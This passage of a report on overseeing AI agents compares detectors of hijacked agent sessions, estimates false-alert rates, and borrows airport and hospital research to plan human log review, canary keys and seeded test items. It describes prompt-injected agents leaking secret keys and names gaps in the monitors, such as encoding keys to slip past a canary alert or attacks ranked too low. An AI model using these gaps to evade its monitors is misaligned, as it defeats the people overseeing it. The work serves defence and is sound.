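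Content detectors can also learn the phrases of a particular benchmark, which a real attacker has no reason to use. Abbasi and colleagues found that five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo traces and in none of the harmless ones. Their detector based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.999 on the synthetic data it had trained on, but only 0.520 on AgentDojo, which is close to guessing.

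A detector trained mostly on attacks can mislabel harmless work as malicious. For an earlier detector, described in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model on about 81,000 examples, an estimated 90% of them focused on attacks. The model labelled 66.7% of harmless traces as malicious. One, which it misclassified as data theft, was a workflow that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. Another was a routine sequence that tested software and installed it on a trial server.

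The 66.7% is only 10 of 15 harmless traces, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The model called the other five harmless traces "suspicious", along with the six attacks it failed to label malicious. If "suspicious" had counted as an alert, the model would have flagged all 30 traces.

### Cheap rules first, then a language model

Having a language model read every action is expensive. The October 2026 system by Zhang and colleagues first applies fixed rules to each action and sends a model only the actions that match. Some rules look at a single action, such as a shell command containing certain words. Others look for a sequence, such as the agent sending something out after sensitive data has entered its context. That example resembles the data-flow check for the token theft. In the tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 inspected the matching actions and also refined the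 rules using examples of missed attacks and false alarms.

The researchers tested the system on 81 unsafe and 68 safe recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. They did not use any of the tasks in these runs to tune the system.

| What the model inspected | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Inspections per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
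| Actions selected by the initial rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by the refined rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The refined rules reduced the number of tokens (the chunks of text that vendors bill for) by 69%, which would save about 3.3 billion tokens over 100,000 runs of this kind. But the system missed ten unsafe runs that full inspection had caught. In five of them, the rules skipped the decisive action, and in the other five the model inspected it but judged it too leniently to flag the run.

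The false-positive rates are less certain than the savings. The 11.8% and 5.9% rates differ by only four safe runs (eight versus four). On a separate validation set, the refined rules flagged 24.2% of the safe runs, twice as many as the initial rule.

The researchers also counted it as a detection when the model's provider refused to process a trace because it contained harmful material. Fourteen of the 59 detections with the refined rules depended on these refusals. Without them, the catch rate could be as low as 55.6%.

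Zhang and colleagues also simulated the theft of a secret key and the destruction of a data store. The system caught all ten attacks in each scenario and flagged none of the ten harmless runs, while using more than 80% fewer tokens than full inspection. Ten harmless runs are far too few to show a low false-positive rate, because a check that wrongly flags a quarter of harmless runs would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. The harmless runs also contained little that could trigger the rules. The researchers want future tests to include legitimate sensitive operations, which are most likely to cause false alerts.

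### Fewer false alerts

The next table applies the published rates to 100,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful. Both rates would change with a company's own tasks, so the results are not forecasts.

| Check and test data | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Alerts | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic agent (synthetic) | 96.3% | 3.3% | 3,300 | 9.6 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 3,800 | 8.8 |
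| Zhang and colleagues, refined rules, OpenAgentSafety | 72.8% | 5.9% | 5,900 | 7.3 |
| Zavrak, decision trees, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 7,100 | 9.3 |
| Del Rosario, 30 traces | 60.0% | 66.7% | 66,700 | 6.0 |

None of these checks would be practical on its own if a person had to read every alert. Raising an alert when any one of several checks fires would add more false alerts. Requiring two checks to fire before raising an alert would reduce them.

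Suppose a session is flagged only when both the check with a 95% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate and a second check, with rates of 90% and 5%, flag it. If their errors are independent, they flag 8.6 harmful sessions and 50 harmless ones, so 15% of the alerts are real. Adding the second check helps much less if both fail on the same tasks. If half of the first check's 1,000 false alerts also trigger the second, 500 remain, and fewer than 2% of the alerts are real.

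It therefore makes sense to combine checks that raise false alarms in different situations. The data-flow rule fires when a developer asks the agent to diagnose a broken integration and answer the customer, but the request check does not, because the request explains those calls. The request check fires when an over-thorough agent looks up customers, but the data-flow rule does not, because the agent sends nothing to an outsider. The token theft triggers both. Volume and sequence checks are a poorer pair, because an unusually large but legitimate job is likely to trigger both.

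Running the check on fewer sessions has a similar effect. Suppose only 2,000 sessions read text from outsiders and also touch a secret table, and that these include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. The original check would flag 8.6 harmful sessions and 20 harmless ones in this group, so 30% of the alerts would be real. It would miss the tenth harmful session, which falls outside the group.

But the false-positive rate probably wouldn't stay at 1%, because harmless sessions in this group look more like attacks. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces but 38.7% of those that resembled attacks. If the 1% rate rose by the same factor, the narrower group would produce 65 false alerts, and 12% of all its alerts would be real, still a large improvement on 1%.

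A check applied to every text an agent reads can flag a much larger share of tasks than of texts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested programs that look for planted instructions in tool results. One flagged 30.1% of harmless results on AgentDojo, but would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks because a task involves several results. Another flagged no harmless results, so the false alarm rate depends heavily on which program is used.

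A company can estimate its false-alert rate by running a proposed rule over last month's logs. Nearly all sessions will be harmless, so the number of alerts is a good guide to the workload. Establishing a very low rate takes many sessions. Zero alerts in 300 harmless sessions is still compatible with a rate of 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless sessions without an alert.

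Some rules can have a very low false-positive rate. For example, the company could put a fake key in the token table and raise an alert whenever its value appears in a message to a customer. In the constructed log, `SELECT *` would have returned the fake key with the real ones, and line 6 would have set off the alert. An attacker who asked for one particular customer's key, or had the agent encode the keys, would avoid the alert.

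## How should limited human review time be spent?

If the company whose agents run 100,000 sessions a month employs one reviewer, and a careful look at a session takes two minutes, that person can review about 5,000 sessions a month, or 5%. Reviewing them all would take about 20 people. Companies appear to have published very little about how many people they assign to this work or how much of the log those people read. Decisions about how to spend review time therefore rest on arithmetic and on evidence from airports, hospitals and network security, where people have looked for rare dangers for much longer.

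### What a random sample catches

Let *f* be the share of sessions the reviewer reads, and *q* the probability that the reviewer recognises a harmful session after opening it. If the reviewer picks sessions at random, the chance of catching any particular harmful session is *f* × *q*. The chance of catching at least one of *k* harmful sessions is

1 − (1 − *f* × *q*)ᵏ.

With *f* at 5%, *q* at 50% and ten harmful sessions, this is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, so the reviewer would find none of them in more than three months out of four.

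Reading twice as many sessions would raise the chance to 40%, but only if *q* stayed at 50%. The same person would have one minute per session, which could lower *q*. The chance would be 26% if *q* fell to 30%, and back to 22% if *q* fell to 25%, because it depends only on the product of *f* and *q*.

At the extreme, the reviewer could skim all 100,000 sessions at six seconds each. This would beat the careful sample as long as *q* stayed above 2.5%. Someone skimming may well reach that rate for a command that erases a disk, but probably not for a query that differs from its neighbours only in a table name.

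The formula also treats each harmful session as a separate chance of detection, although all ten may contain the same planted instruction. If a reviewer would recognise either all ten or none, the 5% sample has a 20% chance of detecting the attack, only slightly lower than before. But if 20 people read everything carefully and all knew and overlooked the same things, they would have a 50% chance instead of 99.9%, because more reading doesn't help people who don't know what the attack looks like.

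### Ranking the sessions by risk

A reviewer can do much better by starting with the most suspicious sessions than by choosing sessions at random. The best evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for intrusions. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) ranked the alerts in eight data sets by simple statistics, such as how many alerts a computer had raised within a minute and how many different rules it had triggered within an hour. In the data set where true alerts were rarest (44 out of 9,186), the top 10% of the ranking contained 43 of them. Ranking by the severity level assigned by each rule's author would have put an average of 28.6 there, and a random 10% would have contained about four.

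Even that top 10% contained about 20 false alerts for every true one. Seven of the eight data sets also came from test networks with simulated users, although the ranking worked just as well on the one from a real company.

The ranking worked largely because network attacks set off many alerts on the same machine, whereas the token theft takes only two calls. The rarity of an alert type was, by itself, no better a guide than chance on average. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) describes ranking tools as often ill-equipped for attackers who use legitimate system commands that look statistically normal, and a prompt-injected agent does much the same.

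The next table compares the options for the company's 100,000 sessions, ten of them harmful. It assumes that *q* is 50%, or 5% when reviewers skim. The check that generates alerts catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The top of the ranking contains seven of the ten harmful sessions. In the last column, the attack looks so ordinary that the software neither flags it nor ranks it near the top.

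| What the reviewer reads | Sessions | Chance of catching at least one | Chance if the attack looks ordinary to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, six seconds each | 100,000 | 40% | 40% |
| A random sample | 5,000 | 22% | 22% |
| Alerts only | About 1,000 | Over 99% | 0% |
| The top of the ranking | 5,000 | 99% | 0% |
| The top 4,500 and a random 500 of the rest | 5,000 | 99% | 3% |

Reading only alerts looks efficient here because the check is good. Three of the published checks would raise more alerts than the reviewer could read. A ranking avoids this problem because the reviewer works down the list until time runs out.

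The ranking should weigh possible damage as well as probability. A session with a one in 1,000 chance of having leaked a production key should be reviewed before one with a one in 50 chance of having spoiled a scratch file. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used a similar idea to choose which of 70 airline customer-service scenarios to retest, giving more weight to serious failures and learning from earlier results. This found five times as much per dollar as testing every scenario equally, but the advantage shrank as the budget approached what was needed to test all 70. Their scenarios also did not change in response to testing, whereas an attacker can learn what a ranking overlooks.

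### Why keep a random sample?

A 3% chance of catching an attack that the ranking overlooks seems low for 500 reviews. The random sample is more useful for estimating how many harmful sessions the ranking misses. Each of the 500 sessions represents 191 of the 95,500 outside the top of the ranking. If the reviewer finds one harmful session in the sample and recognises half of the harmful sessions they open, the best estimate is that about 380 harmful sessions lie outside the top. The true number could be from about 10 to 2,100, but even one find is a good reason to investigate the ranking.

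If reviewers find nothing in one random sample, up to about 1,100 sessions could still have been overlooked. After a year of finding nothing, that limit falls to about 95 a month, provided the agents and attacks haven't changed much. Random sampling can therefore reveal a large number of overlooked sessions, but it can't rule out ten thefts.

Without it, the blind spot tends to grow. Reviewers who tire of false alerts add exceptions to the detection rules, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how such exceptions accumulate and persist. A ranking trained only on reviewed sessions has the same weakness, because nobody corrects its mistakes about the sessions it ranked low.

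### What too many alerts do to people

*Cutting the Fuse* repeats an estimate that a typical company's security operations centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false. At two minutes each, reading them all would occupy 14 people full-time. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. A company should also record this rate for alerts about its AI agents, because dismissed alerts and unopened ones can otherwise look the same in a monthly report.

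Research on how alerts affect decisions has a longer history in hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, the software shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. In the studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, doctors overrode between 56.3% and 95.6% of these warnings. Experts considered between 0% and 95% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself show carelessness, and neither does a high approval rate for agent actions.

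Reviewing a sample of overrides shows more clearly whether they were justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that had already removed many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers accepted 40% of the remaining warnings. The researchers then reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode warnings most often, and judged almost a third of them inappropriate. A company could similarly review a sample of approvals by the developers who approve agent actions most often, and check how many were inappropriate.

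Researchers still disagree about whether people respond less as alerts increase. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million reminders and drug warnings shown to 112 clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. But the number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The paper also cites an earlier review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the override rate. The assumption that *q* falls with volume is therefore plausible, but no one yet knows how fast it falls for agent logs.

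A few studies have tested whether better-chosen alerts change behaviour. In the Netherlands, a panel of specialists considered only 62% of potential drug-interaction alerts relevant to intensive care, according to the medical journal NEJM. In a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations reduced the use of those combinations by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Four of the units had not used drug-interaction alerts before the trial, so the 12% doesn't isolate the benefit of showing fewer alerts.

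*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same source of warnings. One hospital displayed warnings differently by severity and did not let doctors override the most severe. Doctors there complied with all of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the other hospital. Because they could not override these warnings, their full compliance is not evidence of attention. The difference in compliance with moderately severe warnings, 29% compared with 10%, is more informative, although the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

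For agent logs, these results support showing fewer, better-chosen alerts and using a hard block for the few actions that are almost never right. The percentages don't apply to agents, because a drug warning means that software has already found a specific risk, while most approval prompts appear without any suspicion. Attackers may well also look for calls that no longer raise an alert, whereas if a hospital removes a warning that rarely matters, nobody will start prescribing that drug combination to exploit the gap.

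*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of research on preventing drug errors, proposes software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppresses some of them based on those responses. The same approach would be risky for agent approval prompts, because the software would learn from the developer's reflexive keypresses and hide the calls the developer had stopped reading.

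### Fictional bombs in real baggage

A company can measure *q* by adding seeded test items, which are harmless imitations of harmful sessions, to the reviewer's queue. Airports have done something similar for decades, because screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted the item. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives.

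Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million threat image projection tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a fictional item to 2.9% of the bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in nearly 1,200 covert tests, and screeners found 79% of the items.

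Screeners who found more fictional items also found more real ones. A score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which is the difference between a 79% pass rate and one of about 85%. But screeners did better on fictional items than in covert tests, so their scores overstate how many real threats they would catch. The study didn't test whether seeing fictional items makes screeners better at finding real ones. Their scores rose over the four years, perhaps because they had improved or because they had seen the same images before.

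That second possibility is a version of the main objection to seeded items, that reviewers learn to spot the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images and judged 34% unrealistic in some way, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it.

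These flaws seem to have had little effect on the scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other screeners. Threats at odd angles to the rest of the bag's contents were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. This is good evidence against the objection about visual flaws, but it doesn't address reviewers who remember particular images.

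A reviewer might also recognise a test in an agent log by a ticket number that doesn't exist or a table that the company deleted last year. The safest method is to copy a recent real session, change a few calls and the text that led to them, replace any secrets with fake ones, and put the copy in the queue. Reviewers would soon recognise a reused example.

The number of seeded items depends on the precision required. To estimate a catch rate *c* to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, the company needs about

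1.96² × *c* × (1 − *c*) / 0.1²

items. This is largest when *c* is 50%, at about 96. If the catch rate were near the 13.6% in Anthropic's swapped-prompt experiment, which was itself a seeded test with one item per person, about 45 would be enough. Since the company doesn't know the rate in advance, it should plan for about 100. Added to a month's 5,000 reviews, they would make up 2% of the queue, a little less than the airport's share.

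Each kind of attack needs its own 100 items, because a reviewer tested on a mixture of erased disks and token thefts could miss every theft and still have a respectable average. Judging individual reviewers also takes more items. At the airport, each screener needed about 100 tests before the scores were reliable enough for a first impression, and on average more than 200 to reach the minimum reliability recommended when a low score has consequences. The company should also count how often reviewers flag ordinary sessions.

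If the company adds the copies before the software ranks the sessions, it can test the ranking as well. Suppose 70 of 100 copies reach the top of the ranking and the reviewer recognises 35 of them. The company then knows that the whole process catches 35% of the copies, that the software ranked 30 too low, and that the reviewer missed 35.

Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who are used to fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them no test item is present. Log reviewers should therefore start an investigation when they see the message "this was not a test", and they need to know this before the first real case.

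The EU also limits airport screeners to inspecting images for 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study of airport screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The initial drop was only 2%, so short shifts are a sensible precaution for log reviewers but are unlikely to make up for a low detection rate.

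### Before the action or the next morning?

Even a perfect reviewer who opens the log every morning sees the average harmful call about half a day after it ran. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the company can still undo. One reasonable division for the running example is:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a secret where a customer can read it | No, it can only revoke the secret | Before the call |
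| Paying money or emailing a customer | Rarely | Before the call |
| Deleting production records | Yes, with a recent backup that someone has tested | Before the call, unless such a backup exists |
| Reading a secret table | There is little to undo until the data leaves | Before the agent's next outgoing call |
| Editing code under version control | Yes, until someone deploys it | Before deployment |
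| Running tests in a sandbox | Usually | In a daily sample |

The same tool can appear in several rows, as `execute_sql` does in the token theft, so the company can't sort calls by tool name alone.

A company can also make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the support application holds an agent's replies for an hour before customers can see them, a reviewer has time to delete the message with the keys. Delaying only the replies the agent writes after reading a secret table would leave most customers unaffected. The delay helps only if someone checks the held messages within the hour.

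A company could test whether reviewing actions beforehand is worth the interruption by borrowing the design of *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026). In that experiment, an agent in a simulated shop proposes a tool call, which is randomly assigned either to be reviewed by a second model or to run immediately. Comparing the outcomes of the two groups of tasks measures the effect of the review, including any good calls it stops. With human reviewers, the company should randomize review only for reversible actions, since doing so for payments, for example, would let half of them run unreviewed.

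The two kinds of review can also work together. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where software issued 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about one review in 40 changed a patient's treatment. One pair of drug types caused half of the warnings, which suggests that correcting the rule for that pair would have saved more time than hiring another pharmacist.

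The closest equivalent for agents is a call that Claude Code's classifier blocked and a developer then approved. Someone other than the developer could review all such calls the same day, starting with those that sent data out or deleted it.
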